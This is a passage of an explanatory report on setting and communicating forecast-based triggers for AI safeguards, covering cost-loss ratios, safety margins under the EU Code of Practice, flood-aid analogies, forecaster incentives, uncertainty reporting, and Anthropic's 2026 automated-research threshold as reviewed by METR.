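Because users have different triggers, a yes/no forecast suits only some of them. Richardson tested yes/no forecasts of rain five days ahead. Users with a ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, but users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users. Similarly, a company that reports only that it "does not expect" a crossing has chosen a trigger for every reader, including those who ought to prepare when the probability is 5%.

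### Errors near the trigger

Suppose a precaution costs a company 1 and prevents a loss of 20, so the company acts when the forecast probability is at least 5%. If a forecaster gives 3% for events that happen 8% of the time, the company does nothing and loses 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 on average, when it could have paid 1. If the forecaster gives 40% when the true rate is 45%, the company acts either way, so the error costs it nothing. The Brier score adds the same expected penalty for both errors, 0.0025. Calibration therefore matters most near the trigger, which for serious harms means at low probabilities. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) tests how far good calibration leads to good decisions in agriculture, civil protection and renewable energy.

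Calibration at low probabilities is also the hardest to check. Distinguishing a true rate of 8% from one of 3% takes roughly 100 independent forecasts, according to the sample-size formula for prediction intervals. A company without such a record should be wary of any forecast just below its trigger. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which would not have set off a 5% trigger.

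### Where the rule runs into trouble

The cost-loss rule assumes that users can estimate the loss and care only about their average costs. For AI, people often disagree about the size of the loss. If a precaution costs $20 million, the trigger probability is 2% for a loss of $1 billion and 0.02% for a loss of $100 billion, and nobody can show that a forecaster is calibrated at 0.02%.

It can help to calculate the smallest loss that would justify a precaution. At a forecast of 3%, a $20 million precaution is worthwhile if the loss would exceed $667 million, so people who disagree about whether the loss would be $1 billion or $100 billion can still agree to act. The loss must be the average harm that follows a crossing, since a model can cross a threshold without anyone misusing it. If society could not recover from the loss, the average is a poor guide, and a government may prefer to set a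 maximum acceptable probability directly.

Many precautions also prevent only a share *e* of the loss, which raises the trigger to C/(*e* × L). A filter that stops half of the harm doubles the trigger in the example from 5% to 10%. Some precautions may do even less. The Feinstein International Center's *Why anticipatory action in Mozambique had no statistical impact* describes how the Red Cross gave supplies to 855 people ahead of a tropical storm in 2022. Researchers found no statistically significant difference in health or lost possessions between people who received them and people who did not. The supplies may still have had a small effect, but a company should have evidence that a safeguard works before it assumes full protection.

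The rule sets different triggers for different parties when one pays for the precaution and others suffer the loss. If a developer would bear only a tenth of the loss of 20, its trigger is 50%, while society's is 5%. The benefit of a precaution also depends on what competitors do. If three companies have the same dangerous capability and only one secures its model, attackers can use the other two, so the precaution prevents much less harm than it would if all three acted.

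False alarms can make later warnings less effective because staff take them less seriously. When this happens, the best trigger is somewhat above C/L.

### Setting a safety margin

A company also has to decide how far below the threshold to start building a safeguard. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 64 hours, the safeguard takes six months to build, and horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest estimate suggests. In those six months, the horizon would double 6/3.6 = 1.67 times, or grow 2^1.67 = 3.2-fold. If the forecast were exact, the company could wait to start until the horizon reached 64/3.2 = 20 hours.

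Since forecasts are not exact, the company needs a margin for error. Suppose its past six-month forecasts were too low by at most 1.2 doublings in nine cases out of ten. This figure is invented, but a real record could supply one. The margin adds a factor of 2^1.2 = 2.3, and the two factors together come to 7.3. The company should therefore start at about one seventh of the threshold, or 8.8 hours. In general:

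Trigger level = threshold/2^(*T*/*D* + *e*)

Here *T* is the time the safeguard takes, *D* is the doubling time, and *e* is the allowance for error in doublings.

If the trend holds exactly, this margin means the safeguard will be ready 1.2 × 3.6 = 4.3 months before the model reaches the threshold, and the company will have paid for it earlier than necessary.

Whether nine cases out of ten is enough depends on the cost-loss ratio. A company that starts at one seventh of the threshold acts when the chance of crossing it within six months is 10%. If its cost-loss ratio is 5%, it should allow for an error that only one forecast in 20 exceeds. If errors are normally distributed around zero, this error is 1.54 doublings, and the trigger falls to about one ninth of the threshold.

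The result is also sensitive to the other assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them and keeps the 1.2 doublings for error.

| Assumption | Share of the threshold | Trigger for a 64-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1/7 | 8.8 hours |
| The safeguard takes nine months | 1/13 | 4.9 hours |
| The company tests only every two months | 1/11 | 6.0 hours |
| Capability doubles every 2.5 months | 1/12 | 5.3 hours |
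| Better elicitation would raise the measured horizon by half | 1/11 | 5.9 hours |

Nine-month forecasts usually miss by more than six-month ones, so the trigger in the second row should be lower still. A company should avoid counting the same risk twice, since past forecast errors already reflect past changes of pace. Those errors usually don't reflect weak elicitation, because it lowers both the forecast and the outcome used to check it.

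The calculation also assumes that the danger begins at a 64-hour horizon. If it begins at 32 hours, that mistake uses up one doubling of the margin and leaves only 0.2 doublings for errors in the forecast.

The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks by November 2026. At the current pace, they would reach a 64-hour threshold 4.5 months later. A company that had not yet started on a safeguard that takes six months to finish would probably be too late, even before allowing any margin for error.

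### The margin in the EU Code

Signatories of the EU Code have to use a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1 in the European Commission's text, the margin must be appropriate for the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- **Sources of risk**, such as capability improvements after the assessment. The 3.2-fold growth in the example covers this.
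- **Risk assessments**, for which the Code gives the examples of under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The factor of 2.3 covers the accuracy of past forecasts, and elicitation needs its own allowance.
- **Safeguards**, which users might circumvent or disable. This is the problem of partial protection.

The measure contains no formula or minimum size. It also mentions historical accuracy only as an example, so a company could argue that it had met the measure without calculating any past errors.

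A verification record would supply the missing number. Suppose a company has made nine independent six-month forecasts, with errors (outcome minus forecast) of −0.6, −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 doublings. The conformal method sets the 90% limit at the largest underestimate, 1.2 doublings. A company with a shorter record could use errors from other companies' forecasts, if those forecasts were made equally far ahead and used comparable tests.

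Measure 4.2 of the Code requires a company to take action before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so a forecast alone can create a duty to act. Measure 7.2 requires the company to give the AI Office details of its margins and of the conditions in which its justification would no longer hold, so the office could ask where each factor came from. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

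### Acting when nobody can rule out a crossing

Some companies have used a simpler rule that treats a threshold as crossed until tests show otherwise. In 2025, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed the stricter safeguards but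 could not rule this out, so it released the model with them in place.

Anthropic could act quickly because it had started early. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold not to need the safeguards, but its improvement on biological weapons tests suggested that later models might need them. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to prepare the safeguards for its next top model whether or not they turned out to be necessary. OpenAI applied a similar rule to Astra in August 2026 but had to pause some work because its secure environments were not ready.

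This rule is useful when nobody can give a trustworthy probability. It also gives developers a reason to test well, since a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards has to produce better evidence. Anthropic points out that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Under this rule, the safeguards are in place while testers work.

But "cannot rule out" depends on an unstated probability. If staff consider a crossing ruled out when its chance is below 5%, the rule is the same as the cost-loss rule with a ratio of 5%. If they insist on 1% when the ratio is 5%, they will sometimes take precautions that cost more than the expected losses they prevent. For example, if precautions cost 1 per model and a crossing would cause a loss of 20, precautions for ten models with a 3% chance each would cost 10 and prevent expected losses of 6. Unless the probability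 is stated, staff under pressure to release a model could also relax what they mean by "ruled out" without outsiders noticing.

Weak evidence was enough in this case because the safeguards imposed a fairly small burden and were reversible. Anthropic's new filters required moderate extra computing and blocked a narrow range of content, initially only about biological weapons. The company kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic's later "observe or expect" wording for automated research also lets the company act before it has proof, but requires an expectation rather than just doubt.

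### Triggers for flood aid

Aid agencies have more experience acting on uncertain forecasts. Several now agree in advance to release money if a specified flood forecast is issued, and some have measured how often their triggers fail.

*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez et al., 2016) describes a system in Uganda that uses flood forecasts to trigger action. Disaster managers at the Uganda Red Cross estimated how many times out of ten they would accept acting in vain. They settled on about half the time for handing out water purification supplies, digging drainage trenches and moving food to high ground. They rejected evacuation because about a quarter of them would never accept evacuating people in vain.

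The researchers compared forecasts with 2,014 days of readings from the area's only river gauge, then resampled the data 10,000 times to see how much the false-alarm rate could vary by chance. If the Red Cross acted whenever the forecast chance of a flood reached 30%, there was a 24% chance that, in the long run, more than half of its actions would be in vain. Raising the trigger to 70% reduced that chance only to 18%, because the main problem was the short record. Ficchì, a researcher at the University of Reading, reports that the Uganda Red Cross later used 21 years of past forecasts to choose its triggers.

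A limit on false alarms can conflict with the cost-loss rule. If digging trenches costs 1 and saves 20, managers should accept up to 19 false alarms for every flood. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues note that people often say 50% when they are unsure. An AI company should therefore estimate its costs and losses before asking staff how many false alarms they would tolerate.

A United Nations fund uses two triggers for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh (Hassan, 2021, *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*). Agencies get ready when a global model gives at least a 50% chance of a severe flood ten days ahead. They distribute aid when the national forecasting centre predicts, five days ahead, that the river will rise 0.85 metres above the official danger level.

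A test of the readiness trigger on data since 1987 gave these results:

| | River reached the aid trigger level | River stayed below it |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness trigger reached | 2 (1988, 2019) | 3 (1995, 2003, 2004) |
| Readiness trigger not reached | 3 (2013, 2016, 2017) | All other years |

The readiness trigger caught two of the five floods, and three of its five warnings were false. With so few floods, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

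The second trigger includes a safety margin. The agencies wanted to act on floods that reached 1 metre above the danger level, but they set the trigger 15 centimetres lower because the five-day forecasts had an average error of 15 to 30 centimetres. This margin was probably too small, since forecasts made four to five days ahead in 2020 were about 30 to 40 centimetres too low. An average error is also a poor guide to the large misses that a margin is meant to cover, so the agencies would have done better to use the error that only one forecast in ten exceeds.

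Even so, the triggers worked in July 2020. The readiness trigger was met on 4 July and the aid trigger on 11 July. The river passed the trigger level on 14 July, a day earlier than forecast. More than 220,000 people had received help by the time the water became life-threatening. The Center for Global Development found that cash arrived about three months earlier than in a similar response in 2019.

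Using two triggers limits the money spent on false alarms. The international Red Cross federation's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (IFRC, 2025) describes a separate fund with similar triggers. The readiness trigger was met on 9 July 2024, and volunteers surveyed about 5,800 households. Five days later the forecast showed the river falling, so the Red Cross did not hand out cash aid. It had spent about 11,000 of the 218,000 Swiss francs budgeted for that aid.

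AI companies could copy this arrangement by designing safeguards and booking testers at a low probability, and restricting the model only at a higher one. They could also copy the Ugandan system's rule for counting hits, which included a flood at any time in the 30 days after an action because the supplies were still useful. AI safeguards can stay useful for much longer, and the best models rarely lose a capability once they have it. A trigger that comes six months too early is therefore less wasteful than a flood warning with no flood, since its main drawback is six extra months of safeguards.

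### When a warning changes the outcome

Flood aid doesn't affect the height of the river, so agencies can check a flood forecast against the river gauge even if the aid prevented all the damage. AI companies should also score forecasts on something that their response doesn't change. Filters and access rules don't change what the underlying model can do, so testers can still score a capability forecast by running the model without them.

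Pausing training changes the model, so to keep the forecast scorable, forecasters can register probabilities for several stages of training. They might give a 20% chance of the model crossing the threshold at half the planned training compute and 70% at the full amount. If the company pauses halfway, the judge can score the 20% and record the 70% as untested.

Forecasts of harm are harder to score, because a good warning looks like a false alarm when a safeguard prevents the harm. Blocked attempts are partial evidence that the danger was real. Measuring how much harm the safeguard prevented requires a comparison with similar cases that had none, as in the Mozambique study.

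Deleting every forecast that led to action would leave mostly low probabilities in the record. Nobody could then tell whether the forecaster's warnings, the forecasts that mattered most, had been sound.

Scoring forecasters on accuracy can also give them a reason to influence the decision. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of crossing the threshold is 50% if training continues and 2% if the company pauses. The expected Brier penalty for an honest forecast is 0.25 if training continues but only 0.02 if the company pauses. By claiming that the risk of continuing is 95%, the forecaster can persuade the company to pause and get the lower penalty. Nobody can then check the 95% forecast, because it applied only if training continued.

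Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that when a forecast guides a decision, honesty is strictly the forecaster's best policy only if the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. For training decisions, this would sometimes require a company to continue training after a serious warning, which would be reckless. But a regulator could safely randomise tests. For example, it could fully test a random tenth of the models that developers consider far below a threshold, so that every low forecast has some chance of being checked.

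In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proposes making forecasters compete. If each forecaster's reward is their own score minus a rival's, a more predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so neither gains by steering the company towards it. This removes the incentive created by the score, but doesn't help if both forecasters want the same decision for other reasons.

### When the forecaster pays for the precaution

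Boutilier (2011) points out in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* that most scoring rules assume experts care only about their score, but an expert with a stake in the decision will usually have an incentive to misreport. A developer that has to pay for safeguards has such a stake.

The incentive to underreport a risk can be far larger than the scoring penalty. Suppose a developer believes there is an 8% chance that its model will cross a capability threshold, and a forecast of 5% or more would require a safeguard costing $20 million. Reporting 4.9% avoids that cost and adds only (0.08 − 0.049)² = 0.00096 to the developer's expected Brier score. A regulator would have to charge about $21 billion per point of Brier score to offset the savings, or about $2.3 billion per point with the logarithmic score.

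In theory, the regulator could compensate the developer for whatever the decision costs it, so that the developer cares only about its forecast's score. But the regulator would need to know that cost, and the developer has an incentive to exaggerate it. The regulator would also be paying companies to make their own products safe.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. It finds that payments that reward honest recommendations work like shares in the outcome, so the expert gains when the decision maker does. Making developers liable for the harm their models cause would have a similar effect. A developer that bore the whole loss of 20 would have the same 5% trigger as society. However, a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability works worst for catastrophes.

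More practical remedies reduce the developer's influence over the forecast or its stake in the outcome. Independent forecasters could supply the probability, or the trigger could depend on a published trend and an outside test. Splitting the response into stages reduces the stake. If the first stage costs $200,000 instead of $20 million, the developer gains a hundredth as much by avoiding it. That first stage can fund outside testing, so the expensive decision no longer depends on the developer's own forecast. This fits the graded standard, under which cheaper precautions need less verification.

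A regulator can also check whether companies are shading their forecasts to avoid the trigger. If the trigger is 5% and companies submit many forecasts of 4% but hardly any of 6%, some of them probably are. With only a few companies, this pattern could take years to become clear, so the regulator should also compare each forecast with the company's internal plans. A company that reports a 4% chance of crossing the threshold while hiring staff and buying equipment for a model well above it should have to explain the difference.

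## Reporting a forecast's uncertainty

People who act on a forecast, such as executives and regulators, often did not make it and may read only a page or two about it. Careful forecasting is wasted if those pages leave out how likely the threshold is to be crossed or how good the evidence is.

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a company forecasts when its best model will reach a time horizon of 64 hours, the level at which its policy requires a new safeguard. An outside tester has just measured the horizon at 16 hours and will test again on 31 March, 30 June and 31 December. Horizons have been doubling every four months. If that trend continues, the horizon will reach 45 hours by the end of June and 64 hours by the start of September.

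### What to tell a decision-maker

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive for US intelligence agencies known as ICD 203, tells analysts to put their main message first. In a capability forecast, that message is the probability of a crossing. A useful order is:

1. The chance that the model will have crossed the threshold by each date that matters, such as the day the safeguard will be ready.
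2. The full predictive distribution, so that readers who care about a different threshold can find their own probability. The EU Code also accepts a time range, but a range without a probability can't tell them this.
3. The reference forecast, which shows how far the estimate departs from a simple trend.
4. The method's past accuracy over the same length of time, with the number of outcomes.
5. The sources of error, with the size and direction of each.
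6. The evidence that would change the estimate, such as a particular result in the next test.

A forecast should report the tails of its distribution. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives climate scientists the same advice, because unlikely outcomes can do the most damage. A company that acts on a 5% chance of crossing a threshold needs the 95th percentile more than the median.

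### Three kinds of uncertainty

Sampling uncertainty arises because testers run only some of the possible tasks. Measurement error comes from faults in the test, such as wrong human times or uneven elicitation. Model uncertainty concerns the forecaster's assumptions, above all whether the pace of progress will last. Suppose their standard errors for the 30 June result are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 doublings. If they are independent, the total is:

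√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.7²) = 1.0 doublings

| Uncertainty included | 80% interval for 30 June | Chance of 64 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 29 to 71 hours | 16% |
| Sampling and measurement | 24 to 85 hours | 24% |
| All three | 19 to 110 hours | 31% |

A company that reported only the sampling uncertainty would halve the apparent chance of a threshold crossing. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not fully understanding how a system works.

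The report should list the three separately because they need different remedies. Using four times as many independent tasks would halve the sampling error, but the total would fall only from 1.0 to 0.9 doublings. The money might be better spent on an extra test in the spring to check whether the pace is holding.

Weak elicitation needs a separate entry in the report, because past forecast errors usually don't reflect it.

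Readers should also see how the forecast changes under other reasonable assumptions. Each row below fixes the pace of progress, so its probability accounts for only sampling and measurement error.

| Assumption | Median for 30 June | Chance of 64 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 45 hours | 24% |
| Doubling every 6 months | 32 hours | 8% |
| Doubling every 3 months | 64 hours | 50% |
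| Every 4 months, with a fitted curve that lowers horizons by a quarter | 34 hours | 10% |
| Every 4 months, with better tools that raise horizons by half | 68 hours | 55% |

If the company acts at 5%, it would act under every row, so nobody needs to settle the argument about assumptions first. If it acts at 20%, two of the rows would reverse the decision, and the report should include this. The rows have no probabilities, so they don't form a prediction interval. Forecasters should choose the rows before they see the results, or they may keep only the reassuring ones.

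### Likelihood and confidence

A probability doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. A 31% chance based on years of scored forecasts and a 31% chance based on a guess look the same, but a new test result should change the guess much more.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses two scales. Its authors rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how consistent it is. They express likelihood in terms with defined ranges, such as "likely" for 66% to 100%, but Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full distribution or a numerical range when there is enough information. Authors may leave out the confidence level only if it is high or very high. Under that rule, an AI company that published a probability of 31% without a confidence level would be claiming strong evidence for it.

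ICD 203 has seven likelihood bands that don't overlap, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. They should also give the causes of their uncertainty, the signs that would change their judgement, and how that judgement differs from earlier ones.

Medical researchers use a system called GRADE to rate how certain they are that a treatment's true effect lies on one side of a threshold. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and can fall to "moderate", "low" or "very low". *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of steroids for pneumonia. Trials suggested 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52 fewer. If reviewers consider 10 fewer deaths the smallest important benefit, the interval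 crosses that threshold and they lower the rating. If they set the threshold at 5, the rating does not change. Depending on the rating, reviewers write that a treatment "has", "likely has" or "may have" an important benefit.

| System | Likelihood | Strength of evidence | Wording for a 31% chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Seven terms, some overlapping | Five levels of confidence | "Unlikely" (0% to 33%) |
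| ICD 203 | Seven separate bands | Confidence levels | "Unlikely" (20% to 45%) |
| GRADE | No separate scale | Four levels of certainty about one side of a threshold | At best, "likely" below the threshold |

All three wordings sound reassuring, but 31% is about six times a 5% trigger. The IPCC's "unlikely" also covers a 1% chance, and ICD 203 has no term for probabilities below 1%, although some of the worst risks may fall in that range.

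A research brief from NIU, the US National Intelligence University, explains that agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently because ICD 203 did not define them. *Confident, likely, or both* describes similar criticism of the IPCC's scales. AI forecasters could avoid this problem by stating how far new evidence would move the estimate, which tells a reader more than "low confidence" does. For example, if the company restarts its trend from each new result, a March result of 20 hours would lower the June probability to about 12%, and one of 40 hours would raise it to about 54%.

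### How readers understand words and ranges

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports, containing terms such as "very likely". They randomly assigned participants to see the terms alone or with one of three additions: a link to the official table of probability ranges, a note that appeared when they hovered over the term, or the official range in brackets. Participants gave the range of probabilities they thought the authors meant, and the researchers measured how far it overlapped with the official range.

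This measure penalised people for being precise. Someone who took "likely" (officially 55% to 80%) to mean 60% to 75% scored 60%. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) therefore recalculated the results as the share of each participant's range that lay inside the official one.

| Format | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, recalculated |
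|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 51% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% |
| Note on hovering | 40% | 60% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link opened the table, so a glossary at the back of a report will do little. The 82% for people who saw brackets is less impressive because they had the answer in front of them, but it was still far better than the results for the other formats.

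Readers can also misread probability terms in a consistent direction. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested IPCC terms on 25 samples of people in 24 countries. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that most readers interpret the terms conservatively and may therefore underestimate some risks. Adding numbers to the terms helped readers in every country.

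Companies may fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which 4,249 people read short texts about figures such as unemployment. Adding a numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had no clear effect on trust in its source. A vague statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21.

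In one experiment, adding a very wide range (17,000 to 215,000) to a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000 did not significantly reduce trust. Trust did fall significantly when the text gave only the range. In a test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate had no significant effect on trust.

The result seems to hold for forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,309 people in Britain, some of whom saw a prediction of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day for the following week. Adding the range, 371 to 1,081, did not significantly change trust in the number or its source. In the paper's survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to a current hospital figure lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale.

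These experiments suggest that fear of losing trust is a poor reason to leave a range out of a forecast. However, none of the readers had to decide whether to delay a product, and the experiments didn't measure trust after a forecast had failed.

### The case for words

A number can look more exact than the judgement behind it. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive probabilities are poorly calibrated and overconfident. Numbers can also confuse readers. In focus groups described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a confidence interval on the benefits of breast screening confused women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust. Forecasters also need words to explain why they are uncertain.

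Replacing a poorly calibrated 30% with "unlikely" hides the error without correcting it and makes the forecast harder to score. Words can also mislead badly about rare events. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of earlier studies, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. Rounding to "about 30%" is a better way to avoid false precision. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts at first resisted using numbers because they feared readers would think someone had calculated them. The analysts got used to the numbers over an eight-year trial.

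If a report states a probability in both words and numbers, the number should come first. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people tended to picture outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range when they read "unlikely [20% chance]", but not when they read "20% chance [unlikely]". Forecasters should use numbers for the probability and words for the reasons behind it.

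### Four common faults

Each faulty statement below leaves out something that could change a decision.

| Faulty statement | Better statement |
|---|---|
| "Our model will cross the threshold in September 2027." | "The chance that our model has crossed reaches 10% in late April 2027, 50% at the start of September and 90% in about October 2028." |
| "The horizon on 30 June will be 45 hours (95% confidence interval 23 to 89)." | "Our median is 45 hours, with a 95% prediction interval from 12 to 175. The choice of tasks alone would give 23 to 89." |
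| "We found no evidence that the model has reached 64 hours." | "Our longest tasks take people 16 hours, so this test could not have shown a 64-hour horizon. Our earlier estimate of a 30% chance stands." |
| "At 62 hours, the model is below the threshold of 64." | "We measured 62 hours. Allowing for sampling and measurement error, there is about a 47% chance that the true horizon is at least 64. We act at 5%, so we are applying the safeguard." |

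The first statement could lead a company to schedule its safeguard for August, when there would already be a substantial chance that the model had crossed the threshold. The second treats uncertainty about the sample of tasks as if it were uncertainty about the future.

The third is the most dangerous, because a test that would give the same result either way provides no evidence. A weak test provides some. Suppose a model that has crossed a threshold has a 20% chance of solving each of five independent tasks, and a model that hasn't crossed never solves any. A model that has crossed will still fail all five 33% of the time (0.8^5). If the chance of a crossing was 30% before the test, five failures lower it to:

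(0.3 × 0.33)/(0.3 × 0.33 + 0.7) = 12%

The report should give the 12% and explain how often the test would miss a real crossing.

A verdict based on which side of the threshold the estimate falls, as in the last row, makes a small difference look decisive. If the tester had measured 66 hours instead of 62, the verdict would have flipped, but the chance of crossing the threshold would have risen only from 47% to 53%. GRADE has the same weakness, because reviewers choose which claim to rate based on which side the estimate falls.

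### A one-page reporting form

The form below reports the invented forecast. Its revision log gives the reason for each change.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will our best model have a 50% time horizon of 64 hours or more on version 2 of the outside tester's tasks? |
| Date and version | 1 January 2027, version 3, deposited with the regulator |
| Decision | Whether the new safeguard must be ready by 30 June. We act at a 5% chance. |
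| Chance of 64 hours or more | 6% on 31 March, **31% on 30 June**, 74% on 31 December |
| Distribution for 30 June | 10th percentile 19 hours, 25th 28, median 45, 75th 72, 90th 110, 95th 141 |
| Reference forecasts for 30 June | No change: 16 hours, 2% chance. Doubling every six months: 32 hours, 16% chance. |
| Past accuracy | Our three earlier six-month forecasts missed by 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2 doublings (outcome minus forecast). The six-month trend missed by 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. Three outcomes are too few to test calibration. |
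| Standard errors | Sampling 0.5 doublings, measurement 0.5, model 0.7, total 1.0 |
| Known direction of error | Better tools might raise the horizon by half, so the true risk may be higher. |
| Other assumptions | With sampling and measurement error only, from 8% (doubling every six months) to 55% (better tools) |
| Quality of evidence | Weak. We have few past outcomes, and few of the tasks take people more than 32 hours. |
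| What would change the estimate | A March result of 20 hours would lower the June chance to about 12%. One of 40 hours would raise it to about 54%. |
| Revision log, chance for 30 June | 1 October 2026: 18%, first forecast. 10 November 2026: 21%, because the tester corrected its human times. 1 January 2027: 31%, because the latest model reached 16 hours and we had expected 13. |
| Scoring | An independent judge scores the June forecast on 15 July 2027 and the December forecast on 15 January 2028, using the logarithmic score for the threshold and the CRPS in doublings for the distribution. If the tester changes its tasks, it will also run version 2 until then. |

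## Independent review of an estimate near a threshold: Anthropic in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to report an estimate that was almost exactly at one of its own thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if it "observes or expects" a doubling in its rate of progress, largely because of AI. The company published an account of its position in August. METR, which had read the private version, published a different account in November. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

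### From August to November

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers February to July. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, says this rating is noticeably less confident than before because models had saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests.

In the public text, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private text, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private text that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor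 of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate but left out how close it was to the threshold of two. If the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 20%, there is about a 47% chance that the true factor is above two. With a standard error of 10%, the chance is still 44%. Anthropic's view that its estimate was probably too high would lower these chances somewhat, but a reader who sees "not yet" will assume a chance much nearer zero. The sentence also covers only what Anthropic had observed, although the threshold includes what Anthropic expects as well.

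In May, after reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had already asked for evidence that would give earlier warning of such an acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

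That same week, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the published text that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

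The wording "may imminently meet" is a poor fit for a threshold based on expectations, because a company that expects to double its pace soon has already met it. Anthropic may have changed its mind within days because of new evidence, or it may only have interpreted "expect" differently. Outsiders can't tell which, because it published no probability in August or November. The declaration settles a forecast about when Anthropic would say it had met the threshold, but not one about when it would observe a doubling.

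### What each range contains

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, estimates how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was making progress on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, estimates the new trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year. Dividing that by METR's ratio of 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

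The ranges around this figure measure different things, though readers who look only at the headline may take them as competing versions of the same interval. The table combines Brinsa's account with the one in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Acceleration | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | Nothing: this is the main estimate from AECI |
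| 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) | Error in each model's score, but not the choice of models in the fit |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed |
| 1.4 | Including models from all developers |
| 1.3 or 3 | The team's overall judgement, including evidence the public can't see |

The assumption about difficulty matters because an index has to place tasks and models on one scale. When a new model solves tasks that no earlier model could, its gain depends on how much harder those tasks are than the old ones, and few results are available to determine that difference. If the earlier rate stays at 15 points a year, an assumption that makes the latest year's gain 17 points instead of 29 reduces the ratio to 1.1. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right. Saturation makes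 the choice harder because fewer unsolved tasks are left to set the top of the scale.

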